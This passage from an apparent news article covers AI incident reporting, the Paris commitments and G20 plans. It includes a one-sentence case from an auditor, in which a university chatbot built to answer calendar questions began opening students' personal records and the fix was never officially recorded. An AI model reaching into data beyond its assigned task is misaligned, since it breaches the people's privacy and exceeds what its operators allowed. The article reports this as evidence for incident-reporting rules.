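August audits AI systems for a living, so she stands to gain from the last of these. But her experience shows why reporting needs rules. At one university, she found that a chatbot meant to answer questions about the academic calendar had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the problem but didn't officially record it, because nothing required them to. A shared database of incidents would be of limited use if most organisations didn't record theirs.

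The Paris signatories committed to reporting and early warning, but they set no deadline for a report and only recognised the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority when his country leads the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the promises would face a harder test there than at a meeting of governments that already agree.

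Chatham House suspects that lasting rules will come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. Even if that is right, the work on tests and reporting still matters, because governments would otherwise have to invent both while the damage spread.
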